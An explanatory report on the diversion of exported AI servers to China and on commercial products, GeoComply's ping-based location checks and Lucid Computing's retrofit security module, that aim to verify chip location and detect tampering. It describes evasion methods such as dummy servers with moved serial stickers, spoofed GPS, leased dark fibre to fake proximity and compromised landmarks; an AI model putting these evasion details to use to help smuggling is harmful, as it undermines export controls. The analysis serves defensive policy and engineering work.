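# Commercial location tracking and tamper detection for exported AI hardware

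## How exported AI servers are diverted, and what a tracking product must prove

AI chips are processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), used to train and run large AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced of them to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Many chips have reached China anyway. Export officials call it diversion when an exported chip or server moves to a place or user that its export terms do not allow. Smuggling is deliberate diversion.

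Since 2025, a few startups, some older security firms and Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, have offered or begun building products that show where an AI server is running and whether anyone has opened or altered it. They hope to sell these products to chipmakers, server makers, cloud companies and governments that must show that exported chips have stayed where they are allowed to be. Many of the products are still prototypes or proposals.

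### From the chip designer to the end user

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and has them made by contract manufacturers, mostly in Taiwan. A server maker such as Supermicro, Dell or Quanta mounts the GPUs in a server, often eight at a time, with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. The finished server may pass through a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the company that will run it. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) said in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that each of these sales gives smugglers an opening. Because the chips are made abroad, US police also have less chance to notice a diversion or step in.

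In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of an American server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker in a case that covers the whole diversion chain. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* does not name the manufacturer, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling volumes, identifies it as Supermicro. The charges are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

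According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers in its own name, with false papers presenting it as the end user. The manufacturer assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its Taiwan facilities and delivered them to the buyer. A logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The buyer spent about $2.5 billion on servers between 2024 and 2025, and servers worth at least $510 million went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

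Other cases followed different routes. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes the October 2026 arrest of a Californian technology company's owner, who had allegedly used false paperwork to send servers worth more than $300 million to China. The servers went through Malaysia and Singapore, and one order covered 27 machines for about $7.6 million, according to Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports on servers falsely declared to customs as "electric components" on their way between two other Asian countries.

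Small shipments follow the same routes. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of some $270,000 each, which is roughly the price of a single server in the Californian case. Kondi also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips as part of larger contracts. A tracking scheme must therefore work for both a warehouse full of servers and a handful of loose chips.

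### How many chips

Tavenner cites an unattributed estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, has a similar estimate of 466,000 chips through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 211,000 to 1,086,000. Because many of the chips were recent models, Epoch AI equates their computing power to that of about 660,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. That would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

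Epoch AI estimated its total in two ways. The export-side estimate started with the known allegations, discounted them for error, and scaled them up for undetected cases, giving a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The other estimate multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each might handle, giving a median of about 700,000. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though both estimates use some of the same press reports. An earlier model from the Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2025), put the total for 2024 alone at around 140,000 chips, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

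Most of the spread comes from uncertainty about what share of smuggling is detected, which Epoch AI puts at anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. The publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Dividing by the detection rate gives a total of about 375,000 if 80 percent is detected and 3 million if 10 percent is, before any discount for false allegations.

Court cases and press investigations can therefore give only an uncertain lower limit on the scale of diversion. Feldgoise treats the ten or more known schemes as a minimum. Epoch AI calls its own sum of cases "neither a ceiling nor a floor" because courts have tested few of the allegations and some of the chips may never have arrived, but it thinks the true total is almost certainly higher.

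Two cases also account for most of the total. Of the roughly 157,000 chips in Epoch AI's table of diversion cases, 80,000 come from the Supermicro case and 50,000 from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. The Megaspeed figure is for GPUs that are unaccounted for. The company had imported at least 136,000, and Nvidia could account for about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI counted the two cases separately, but in December 2026, *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (Viviani, 2026) reported a new indictment that ties Megaspeed to the $2.5 billion Supermicro scheme. If the two cases involve some of the same servers, the table counts those servers twice.

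### What BIS can check today

BIS looks for diversion in trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and the results of visits to buyers abroad, according to Tavenner's interview. These methods catch smugglers, as the indictments show, but most depend on documents somebody filed at the time of sale or on a person who decides to talk. A server sends nothing to BIS when its owner resells or moves it. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the bureau has "no reliable way" to know where chips will end up after the first export.

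A site visit is the only method that looks at the hardware itself, and smugglers have learned to stage it. In the $2.5 billion case, the defendants allegedly put thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working physical copies, where the real ones should have been. Some were placed in a rented warehouse for the manufacturer's own audit in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025, surveillance cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and move them onto the dummies and their boxes. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen cited a December 2024 press investigation that found an earlier version of this method, in which smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and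 stuck them on other machines. Matching stickers to an invoice therefore doesn't prove that the exported servers are present.

Staff and money limit the number of visits. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* described the bureau's resources in 2025 as extremely constrained. Congress has since raised the bureau's budget for fiscal 2026 by 23 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. But the bureau was still short of staff in April 2026, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026).

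The Bureau of Industry and Security has also moved its checks earlier. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, except for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. A licence lets officials examine a buyer before shipment, but it does not show what happens to the server afterwards. The proposed Chip Security Act would fill that gap by requiring location checks on exported chips.

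### The trackers that agents hid in shipments

US authorities have secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments under investigation, according to two people with direct knowledge quoted in *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, an August 2025 Reuters story in The Citizen. Five others in the server trade knew of trackers in shipments from makers including Dell and Supermicro, usually in the packaging. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes, smaller ones inside the packaging, and some inside the servers. Reuters could not establish how often agents placed trackers.

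The practice dates back to at least 1985, when customs officers put a tracking device in a crate of Hughes Aircraft equipment. Agents sometimes act on administrative approval and sometimes on a judge's warrant; a warrant makes the evidence easier to use at trial. The manufacturer may consent to the tracking or be unaware of it. I-Connect007's *U.S. Uses Secret Trackers to Trace AI Chips Diverted to China* (2025) quotes Nvidia's response to the story: "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products."

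A hidden tracker works only until someone finds it, and people who trade in diverted servers now look for trackers. Two China-based resellers told Reuters that they regularly search diverted servers for them, and a court filing quotes one alleged smuggler telling another "you must look for it carefully". A tracker hidden in the packaging foam also stops following the server once someone throws the packaging away.

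Unlike a secret tracker, a commercial product is known to the customer, who has agreed to it and can study it for years with the server on a bench. The product therefore cannot rely on secrecy and has to tie its report to the hardware by means that the owner cannot easily copy or detach. The owner has also undertaken to keep it responding, so silence is a reason to send an inspector, which it would not be with a secret device. A commercial product can also cover every server a company exports, whereas agents need a suspicion before they pick a shipment. However, disclosure can make sales harder. China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over possible "backdoors" in its chips, and a foreign buyer may ask what else a tracking device can do.

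### How a machine identifies itself

The products replace the sticker with a cryptographic key, a secret number stored inside the hardware. A small protected circuit, called the root of trust, holds the key. When the device starts, this circuit checks the first piece of built-in software (firmware) before letting it run. That piece then checks the next, and so on. If somebody has altered any of them, the check fails or leaves a record.

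Attestation is a signed statement by the device of what it is and what software it runs. An outside computer sends a fresh random number, so that an old answer can't be replayed. The device combines the number with a record of its software, signs the result with its key and returns it. The outside computer then checks the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer. Recent Nvidia GPUs can already do this, which is why researchers have proposed combining attestation with a timed reply to limit how far away the chip can be. The signature shows only that the reply was signed with the device's key. Someone who extracted the key could answer from another machine, so attestation depends on how well the circuit protects the key.

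Confidential computing uses the same mechanisms to protect a program while it runs. The processor encrypts and isolates the program's memory so that even the server's operator cannot read or change it, and attestation lets the program's owner check that this protection is on. A tracking company can use such a protected area to run its software on somebody else's machine.

Servers also contain a second, much smaller computer called the baseboard management controller (BMC). It has its own firmware and usually its own network connection, and it works even when the main processors are off. Technicians use it to remotely restart a server, read its temperature sensors or update its firmware. In many newer servers, the BMC sits on a Data Center Secure Control Module (DC-SCM), a plug-in board that carries the management and security functions, including a root of trust. Because the board is separate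 and follows a published standard, a company other than the chipmaker can design one with tracking built in.

### Chip, server or rack

A key inside the GPU stays with it even if someone removes the GPU and sells it alone. But only the chip's designer can put a key there, and the GPU can respond only when it has power and working software. Nvidia's own tracking software uses this chip-level approach.

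A system-level key, on the server's board or control module, identifies the machine around the chips. Firms other than the GPU maker can supply it, one device covers eight GPUs, and it can report while the GPUs are idle. However, if an owner moves the GPUs to another chassis, the board will still correctly report that it is in the approved building. The management controller can list the GPUs it finds, but that list is only as trustworthy as the controller's firmware unless each GPU also signs with its own key.

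A rack is the cabinet that holds the servers, and Nvidia's NVL72 design joins 72 GPUs in one rack. A sensor on a rack is cheap per chip and can detect a door opening or the whole cabinet moving, but it can't detect one missing server without an inventory of the rack's contents.

### Four claims

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, divides the task into verifying where chips end up, who has them and what they do. Four narrower claims are more useful for judging products: the device is genuine, it is in the stated country, nobody has opened it, and its user is doing what the export papers declared. A vendor may have good evidence for one of these claims and none for the others.

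The dummy servers show how the first two differ. They were in the right country, in the warehouse listed in the papers, but they were fakes. A request for attestation would have exposed them at once, because a non-working copy has no key to sign with. The real servers could have passed the same request from a data centre in China. A location result is useful only if it comes from the device that holds the key and somebody knows where that device should be. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) therefore recommends making one body responsible for the intended location of each chip, even after the chip changes hands.

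Tamper evidence is separate from evidence of location. A server can cross a border in an unmarked box with every seal on its case intact, and an owner can sell a server's GPUs while the rest of it stays in the approved building and its control module still signs correctly. An opened case does not prove diversion, because technicians also open servers to replace failed parts, so tamper records need to be checked against repair records.

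The declared use is the hardest claim to support from inside the machine. When Epoch AI published its study in April 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent computing power abroad without breaking US rules. Under the November rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that will supply significant computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. A rental contract can therefore breach the export terms even if the server is genuine, sealed and never leaves Malaysia. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, so whether a rental to the same customer needs a licence can depend on which program the customer runs.

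Attestation and confidential computing can help with part of this by showing which program ran, but an approved program can also run in the wrong country. Neither can show who owns a company, because the keys in a GPU don't identify shareholders. Kondi found that Megaspeed, for example, has a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

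## GeoComply: estimating location from network delay

GeoComply checks internet users' locations for companies that may serve them only in certain places. A betting site must confirm that a customer is in a state where online betting is legal, and a broadcaster that a viewer is in a country where it holds the rights. GeoComply's clients include FanDuel, Amazon Prime Video and the BBC, according to NBC News. The company has done this work for more than 15 years and says its software is on over 200 million devices.

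The company now offers chip exporters a related service. According to GeoComply's sales page, *Location verification for export controls*, the service uses network delay to help an exporter judge whether a device is in its declared country, a high-risk region or a country of concern. It also flags signs that someone is masking the location, for instance with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through another computer. The exporter sets the risk thresholds and decides how to respond to a flag. Exporters can book a demonstration, but the page lists no customers, price or error rate for the chip service.

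In February, GeoComply and the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, published *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a short report that explains the method and urges Congress to pass the bill of the same name. The bill's location checks would create customers for GeoComply. Exporters could also comply through physical inspections, but GeoComply expects location verification to become the main technique. In June, GeoComply and five other companies that track sensitive shipments sent congressional leaders a letter supporting the bill, which ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* (2026) summarised.

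GeoComply's experience with phones and laptops only partly applies to servers, because phones and laptops can use satellite positioning such as GPS and servers usually can't. Satellite signals are weak, and a data centre's walls, metal racks and radio noise block them or drown them out. Even with an antenna on the roof, the building's owner controls which signals reach the receiver. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report that much of the later debate draws on, cites researchers who built a device to fake GPS signals for about $200. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the signals it gets, so a receiver in Shenzhen that gets convincing copies of the signals available in Singapore will report that it is in Singapore.

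GeoComply proposes ping-based location verification for chips. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the device a message and times the signed reply. The device can be no farther away than a signal could travel and return in that time. Nvidia's tracking tool uses the same principle, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

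### From milliseconds to kilometres

Light in a glass fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most 100 km. An owner might exceed that limit by using a satellite or radio link, which can carry a signal faster than fibre. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, so the absolute limit is 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time.

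Suppose an exporter has sold a server to a company in Singapore, where there is also a landmark. Shenzhen, a centre of the Chinese electronics trade, is about 2,600 km away.

| Round trip to the Singapore landmark | Farthest distance in fibre | Farthest distance on the strict bound | Could the server be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 400 km | 600 km | No |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only over a link faster than fibre |
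| 35 ms | 3,500 km | 5,250 km | Yes |

A reply from a server in Shenzhen takes at least 17 ms by any known means and at least 26 ms by fibre, so a 4 ms reply rules Shenzhen out. A 35 ms reply is inconclusive because it could come from a server in Shenzhen or from one in Singapore whose traffic was delayed by congestion. An official who treated it as proof of smuggling would soon accuse an honest customer.

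The 4 ms reply also doesn't establish which country the server is in. Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra are within 400 km of Singapore, so the server could be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. In 2024, IAPS distinguished between showing that a chip is not in a restricted country, which needs only an upper limit on its distance from a landmark, and finding out where it is with no prior claim to test, which is much harder. On its sales page, GeoComply promises something in between, a check on the declared country, which is easy to provide for Australia and hard for Singapore.

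IAPS worked through a Japanese case using real ping times between data centres. The round trip between a landmark in Osaka and a chip in Tokyo took about 9.3 ms. At fibre speed, that puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka, which excludes China. A chip in Shanghai would take about 48.5 ms, which allows 4,848 km and excludes very little. But the Tokyo result depends on assuming that the signal travels at fibre speed. On the strict bound, the same 9.3 ms allows 1,400 km, and Shanghai is only about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the test could not confirm that the Tokyo chip was outside China. IAPS expected such failures to be common on the strict bound, perhaps in more than half of all cases. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem, so the method depends heavily on where the landmarks are.

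### Placing and calibrating the landmarks

The 2024 IAPS report left many details open. A later design document, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, sets out the procedure step by step, drawing on interviews with seven academic specialists. The operator first rents servers to use as landmarks in countries that legally import many AI chips, and rents more of them near the borders of restricted countries, with Taiwan a particular concern. Each landmark should connect directly to the internet providers that the chip owners use, because some cloud companies carry traffic over long private networks, and a detour on one makes a nearby chip look distant.

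The operator then calibrates the landmarks, because data crosses the internet much more slowly than light travels through a straight fibre. Cables go around mountains and seas, and every router adds a small delay. In one example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 km, although the cities are 7,500 km apart. Some routes are much slower for their distance. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times farther away.

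To calibrate, the landmarks ping one another. Their positions are known, so each ping gives a delay and a true distance. The operator uses many such pairs to draw a curve that gives a distance limit for each delay, set so that about 95 percent of the observed pairs fall within it. The curve might turn a 4 ms reply into a limit of 250 km instead of 400 km, and the smaller circle can distinguish between countries that a circle based on the speed of light alone would both include.

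The drawback of calibration is that about one untampered measurement in twenty will come from farther away than the curve allows. If these errors were independent across five landmarks, at least one of the five circles would exclude the device's true position 23 percent of the time. A calibrated system therefore has to tolerate a few wrong circles even when nobody is cheating.

### The challenge and the reply

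Most data centres have firewalls that block unexpected messages from outside, so the owner has to let the landmarks' messages through. In the design document's procedure, the chip first contacts a landmark over an encrypted connection, and each shows the other a certificate. That landmark then passes the chip's network address to other landmarks within range of where the chip is supposed to be.

Each landmark sends the chip an attestation request with a fresh random number, so the owner can't prepare the answer and leave it on a cheap computer next to the landmark. GeoComply's report describes the chip's key as impossible to extract, but *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that someone with physical access to the chip might be able to extract it.

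Only the real chip should be able to give the timed reply. In GeoComply's account, the chip first signs a challenge to prove its identity, and the landmarks then ping it. If those pings needed no key, the real chip could sign from Shenzhen while a small computer in Singapore answered them. Timing the signed reply closes this gap, but signing time then counts as distance, and five milliseconds of computing add 500 km to the circle's radius. The operator can subtract the usual signing time, but an owner who finds a way to sign faster could then keep the chip farther away than the estimate shows. Tee and Happel raise the same problem for the slower computations they propose in place of keys.

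Most GPUs can't run a network protocol, so the server's main processor (CPU) communicates with the landmark for them. The CPU should only pass on messages that the GPU has signed. If the CPU held a copy of the GPU's key, or could reach the GPU over a long-distance link, the measurement would locate the CPU instead of the GPU, which could be anywhere. Newer products that package the two chips together reduce this risk because the owner can't easily separate them.

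Each landmark sends about 20 pings in a row and keeps the fastest reply, which has the least added delay because congestion can only lengthen a round trip. The landmark converts that round-trip time into a distance, signs the result and shares it with the other landmarks.

### Combining circles and raising a flag

The delay to one landmark places the device within a circle on the map. A second and third landmark give more circles, and the device must be in the area where they all overlap. Delay to a landmark in Singapore may not distinguish a server in Singapore from one in Kuala Lumpur, but a very fast reply to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur would rule out Singapore.

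The landmarks need checking as well. An attacker who takes one over can report any delay, including one too short for the real distance. In experiments that IAPS cites, controlling a third of the landmarks moved an estimated position by about 700 km. GeoComply has the landmark servers ping one another continually to detect any server whose timings stop matching its stated position. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a protocol by Peiyao Sheng and colleagues, adds signatures to ordinary pings and combines the results in a way that tolerates some dishonest participants.

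A landmark's registered location can also be wrong without any attack. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) located a rented GPU using 169 public measurement probes. One probe measured a round trip of under a millisecond, which was physically impossible from its distant registered location, because it had been registered in the wrong place. The other 168 probes gave consistent results, so the researchers could discard it, but such an error might go undetected in a scheme with only three or four landmarks.

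*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version in which the device contacts the landmark, measures the delay itself and reports only that it is in an allowed area. This keeps its location more private, but the device itself then needs to check the landmark's certificate. Otherwise, its owner could place a false landmark nearby to make the device appear to be in an allowed area.

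A single odd result is weak evidence, so the design document recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the suspicious pattern persists. The operator can then trace the messages' route or ask the internet provider about it before anyone opens an investigation.

Repeated checks can also reveal diversion that a single inspection misses. GeoComply's report cites press claims that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek obtained chips that were first installed in data centres in other countries. According to those claims, inspectors from the server makers approved the installations, and smugglers then dismantled them and shipped the parts to China. Regular pings would have gone unanswered once the machines were switched off, but they would not have shown where the machines went, because chips in transit have no power or network connection. IAPS's 2026 paper likewise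 notes that the method cannot track chips on their way from the exporter to the first data centre.

### Why a device can look farther away but not nearer

An owner who wants to confuse the measurement can easily delay the reply, either by holding it before sending or by routing it through a distant city. The delay enlarges the circle of possible locations, but the owner can't answer a random challenge before it arrives.

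A relay doesn't make the chip look closer either. Suppose a computer in Singapore receives the challenge and forwards it to the real chip in Shenzhen. The computer has no key, so it must wait for the chip's signature, and the delay measured at the landmark is still at least 17 ms. A VPN fails for the same reason. GeoComply's report concludes that it is physically impossible to make a chip look closer to a server than it is.

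This is true of the speed-of-light circle but not quite true of the smaller, calibrated one, which is drawn on the assumption that the message took an ordinary internet route. An owner could lease dark fibre, spare cable that telecom companies rent out for private use. Without the usual detours and congestion, the chip's replies would arrive faster than the calibration curve predicts, and the chip would look nearer than it is. IAPS put the price of one strand at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. For the 100 km or so between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland, that comes to between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which is not much for someone hiding a large cluster.

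How much this matters depends on the distance. Even over the best private cable, a reply from Shenzhen can't reach Singapore in under 26 ms. But Qingdao, in China, is only about 600 km from Seoul, so a reply over private fibre could arrive in 6 ms, and a calibration curve might well convert 6 ms to a distance within South Korea. A cautious operator in Seoul would have to go back to the strict bound and accept only replies faster than 4 ms.

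If the software estimates a single most likely position, an owner can use delays to shift that estimate as well as make it less precise. The software treats a longer delay as a greater distance, so delaying replies to some landmarks more than others can push the estimate in a chosen direction. IAPS cites a 2010 study in which researchers moved an apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74 percent chance of avoiding detection. The method works best over a few hundred kilometres, because a chip that could be in either Canada or South Africa would attract attention.

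IAPS's remedy is a hard time limit. If a reply is too slow to exclude the restricted country, the chip fails the test, whatever the reason for the delay. For the Singapore landmark, the limit would have to be about 13 ms, because the Chinese island of Hainan is some 600 km closer than Shenzhen. A data centre that is really in Singapore should meet that easily. Adding delay would then make a chip fail instead of disguising its location, though slow local networks would cause some false alarms. The limit also suits a regulator with few staff better than a map of estimated positions would, because each chip is either shown to be outside the restricted country or not.

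### Published error figures

Advocates of the bill quote quite small errors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* gives about 50 miles (80 km). The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) gives a median of about 60 miles (97 km) and calls this precise enough for "near perfect country-level accuracy". The median doesn't support that claim, because half of the errors are larger and it is little guide to how large the worst ones are. Even a much smaller error could place a chip in the wrong country. The Malaysian state of Johor, which has many data centres, begins about a kilometre from Singapore across a narrow strait.

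The design document cites research supporting the figures, with a median error of under 100 km in Europe using 80 landmarks and similar precision in the United States using 450. Both regions have dense, well-connected networks, but diverted chips tend to pass through Southeast Asia. The document calls for tests in the countries where the chips are supposed to be. A 2024 IAPS survey of published methods gave a range from about 10 km to about 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and the landmarks.

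Alpay and Alpay provide the most useful recent measurements because they tested actual rented GPUs and show what happens when landmarks are scarce. They used probes around the world to time connections to each machine. For one with an Nvidia B200, a current data-centre GPU, the nearest probe received a reply in 0.79 ms, so the machine could be at most 79 km away from it. Together, the probes' measurements placed the machine within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named and ruled out all 11 false locations the researchers tried.

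For an older V100, the nearest usable probe was farther away. Its circle had a radius of 298 km, and the method placed the machine within 270 km of its stated site, even with 167 probes. In another run, only 30 landmarks replied, and the tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. This ruled out New York and Mumbai for a machine supposedly in Sofia, but not Reykjavik. One landmark close to the machine therefore narrows its location more than dozens far away.

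These results are for hosts that were not trying to cheat. The probes also timed a reply from the machine's network port, so the figures leave out any time a GPU would need to sign a challenge. The circles would be somewhat larger in a real scheme.

### The H100 demonstration

By July 2025 a team had run the method on an Nvidia H100, one of the chips that smugglers have moved to China. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, credits "a small team of data center security experts", whom it does not name. The team published the demonstration on ping-location.info and wrote that generalist software engineers had built the prototype in a few weeks. It used off-the-shelf software and the chip's confidential computing features. Transformer reported that the landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, which lets customers run programs in Google's data centres.

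The demonstration is mainly evidence that the technology is feasible. It ran on a chip already on sale, with no hardware changes or purpose-built landmarks, after trade associations had called the technology untested. It is weaker evidence of accuracy, because the think tank does not report a measured error, the number of landmarks or any attempt to fool the system. In 2026, IAPS still called the prototype rudimentary. Using rented cloud servers as landmarks also has a drawback, since the big cloud companies run the kind of private networks that can add delay.

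Even with a working prototype from outside Nvidia, only Nvidia can put the necessary update into the firmware of every exported GPU. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a former firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he did not think the update would be much work for the company. GeoComply makes no chips, so it would have to work with Nvidia or with someone else who controls a key inside the server.

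### How many landmarks, and at what cost

IAPS made the first cost estimates in 2024 and called its arithmetic "extremely tentative". It thought several dozen landmarks at most would be enough to show that chips were not in restricted countries. North America, Western Europe and Australia would need only a few each, because they are far from China and Russia. In East Asia and Eastern Europe, each major city or subregion might need its own landmark.

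IAPS estimated that each landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Fifty of them would cost about $375,000 to $1.1 million over three years, which roughly fits IAPS's overall estimate of less than $1 million to set up the system and maintain it for several years.

Later estimates are much higher. By 2025, according to Transformer, IAPS was assuming 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. IAPS repeated that range in 2026, along with a one-off cost of under $1 million to develop the firmware. The larger number of servers would suit the harder task of determining which country a chip is in. None of these estimates comes from running such a network, and CSET has since simulated the costs separately.

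Even the highest estimate, $12.5 million, is small compared with the value of the hardware. It would buy about 44 servers at the prices in the Californian smuggling case. The estimates cover software and landmarks but not the people who would follow up each flag. The cost of that work depends on how often chips fail the test despite being in their declared location, which nobody has yet measured on a large fleet of exported servers.

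## Lucid Computing: a security module added to existing servers

GeoComply can time a server's replies, but it needs another party's key inside the machine. Lucid Computing, a US startup, is building a board that would hold such a key and plug into servers already in use. The board is part of a larger system that records where a server is, how much computing it does and which AI model it runs. Lucid is installing a first version in two servers at a European research institute, where a separate team will try to break it.

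### The company and its products

Kristian Rönn and Greg Kollmer founded Lucid, which incorporated in Delaware in December 2024. According to *Lucid Computing*, a page from the MATS fellowship programme for AI safety researchers, Rönn worked on global catastrophic risks at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before co-founding Normative, a carbon-accounting company. As an engineering student at Columbia, Kollmer co-developed a wireless sensor network for early landslide detection.

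Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026), a company profile from November, reported a staff of 15 and a $13 million seed round, an early sale of shares to investors. Investors included Juniper Ventures, the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund and Lionheart Ventures, which has also invested in Anthropic. A French property-media group, Acheter-Louer.fr, paid $249,992 for 0.24 percent of the company, which implies a total value of about $104 million. The profile gives 4 November as the closing date but says the 0.24 percent assumes the round closes in full, so the final sum may be below $13 million.

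Lucid's main product is a signed record that the company calls an AI Passport. A customer runs an AI model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), the protected area that confidential computing creates in a processor, and Lucid's software issues a record each time the model answers a request. The record identifies the model, includes the machine's attestation and lists the results of any policy checks. Lucid also has a registry of enrolled AI chips, a network of landmark servers, and software that matches the evidence to European data-protection and AI law and to US export controls.

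Not all of this is on sale. Location verification is still in development, according to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, its account of the research-institute project. Lucid's revenue comes from engineering services and from renting out computing power through its own neocloud, a cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. Lucid says it has signed its first commercial contracts, but Nexithon Technologies names no customers and gives no prices.

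Checking on exported chips is now one of several uses for Lucid's technology. An exporter mainly needs the registry and the landmarks. The receipts could also help an AI company that wants to prove it is running the same model it tested, or a business whose contract requires its data to stay in the European Union. Lucid contributes to Sovereignty Certificates, a proposed open standard for proving which jurisdiction a processor is operating in. Like ping-based location verification, the standard relies on physical limits on where the processing can have happened. It still needs work, and MATS suggests that fellows study how it fails, which of its guarantees hold on real networks, and what evidence an export regulator would need in practice.

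Receipts are easier to supply for rented machines than for exported ones. Nexithon Technologies points out that the strongest guarantees hold only when one operator controls everything from the hardware to the network. Lucid has that control in its own neocloud, but an exported server belongs to the customer whose honesty is in question, and that customer can open the case. The European test is closer to export conditions because Lucid doesn't own the servers.

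### Inside the retrofitted servers

The institute, which Lucid does not name, receives government funding and runs computing clusters for users in its own country. It has agreed to let Lucid install equipment in the path of live work. The two servers hold eight Nvidia H100 GPUs each. Lucid wants to support claims about where the computing happens, how the operator uses the servers, and which model they have loaded. For example, an operator might claim that during a certain period its cluster only ran finished models (inference) and did not train new ones.

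Lucid's control module starts before the server's main processors. It plugs in as a standard DC-SCM board, so Lucid can supply it without Nvidia's help. Servers without a slot for this board would need a different retrofit. Lucid is building the prototype around a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture, so Lucid can correct mistakes without ordering a new chip.

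The module checks the other components' firmware before the server runs it. Malicious software on the main processors can't easily suppress this check, because it happens on separate hardware before those processors start. The module also holds the key that identifies the server, and it signs readings of the server's power use.

Power use gives a rough measure of how much computing a chip has done. Engineers can run a known amount of work on an H100, record the energy it takes, and use the ratio to estimate later work from later readings. Lucid aims for an error of at most 10 percent on such benchmarks. For sixteen GPUs running for 30 days, a 10 percent error would be 1,152 of 11,520 GPU-hours, equal to 1.6 GPUs working nonstop for the month. Because programs differ in how much energy they use per calculation, an estimator that meets the target on benchmarks could do worse on the institute's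 everyday jobs.

Lucid relies on the TEEs in the processors and GPUs to attest the running software and the loaded model, because an electricity reading can't show which model used the power.

The servers' traffic passes through a programmable network card, which Lucid calls a FlexNIC, and a traffic shaper, a device that limits how fast data can flow. A low limit slows undeclared training across several sites, because GPUs training one large model together must exchange far more data than GPUs answering separate requests. The card also sends inference requests along randomly chosen routes, which presumably makes it harder for an operator to set up one compliant machine to handle the requests that will be checked. It records measurements of the traffic but not the contents. Lucid Computing says the system never copies or keeps the full traffic, which is important for operators with confidential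 customers.

A separate computer in the cluster, the Assurance Node, collects all these signals. The operator gives it a signed list of jobs, the Verifiable Job Manifest. The node compares the list with the power readings, attestations and network records, applies rules the parties have agreed on, and issues a receipt. Each receipt contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, so deleting or rewriting an old receipt breaks the chain.

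Suppose the manifest lists light overnight inference with one approved model, but the operator trains a different model. The power readings will probably be too high for the declared work, and the TEEs will attest the wrong model or none. To get a clean receipt, the operator would have to falsify several signals so that they agree. Lucid calls this defence in depth and says it avoids relying on a single root of trust.

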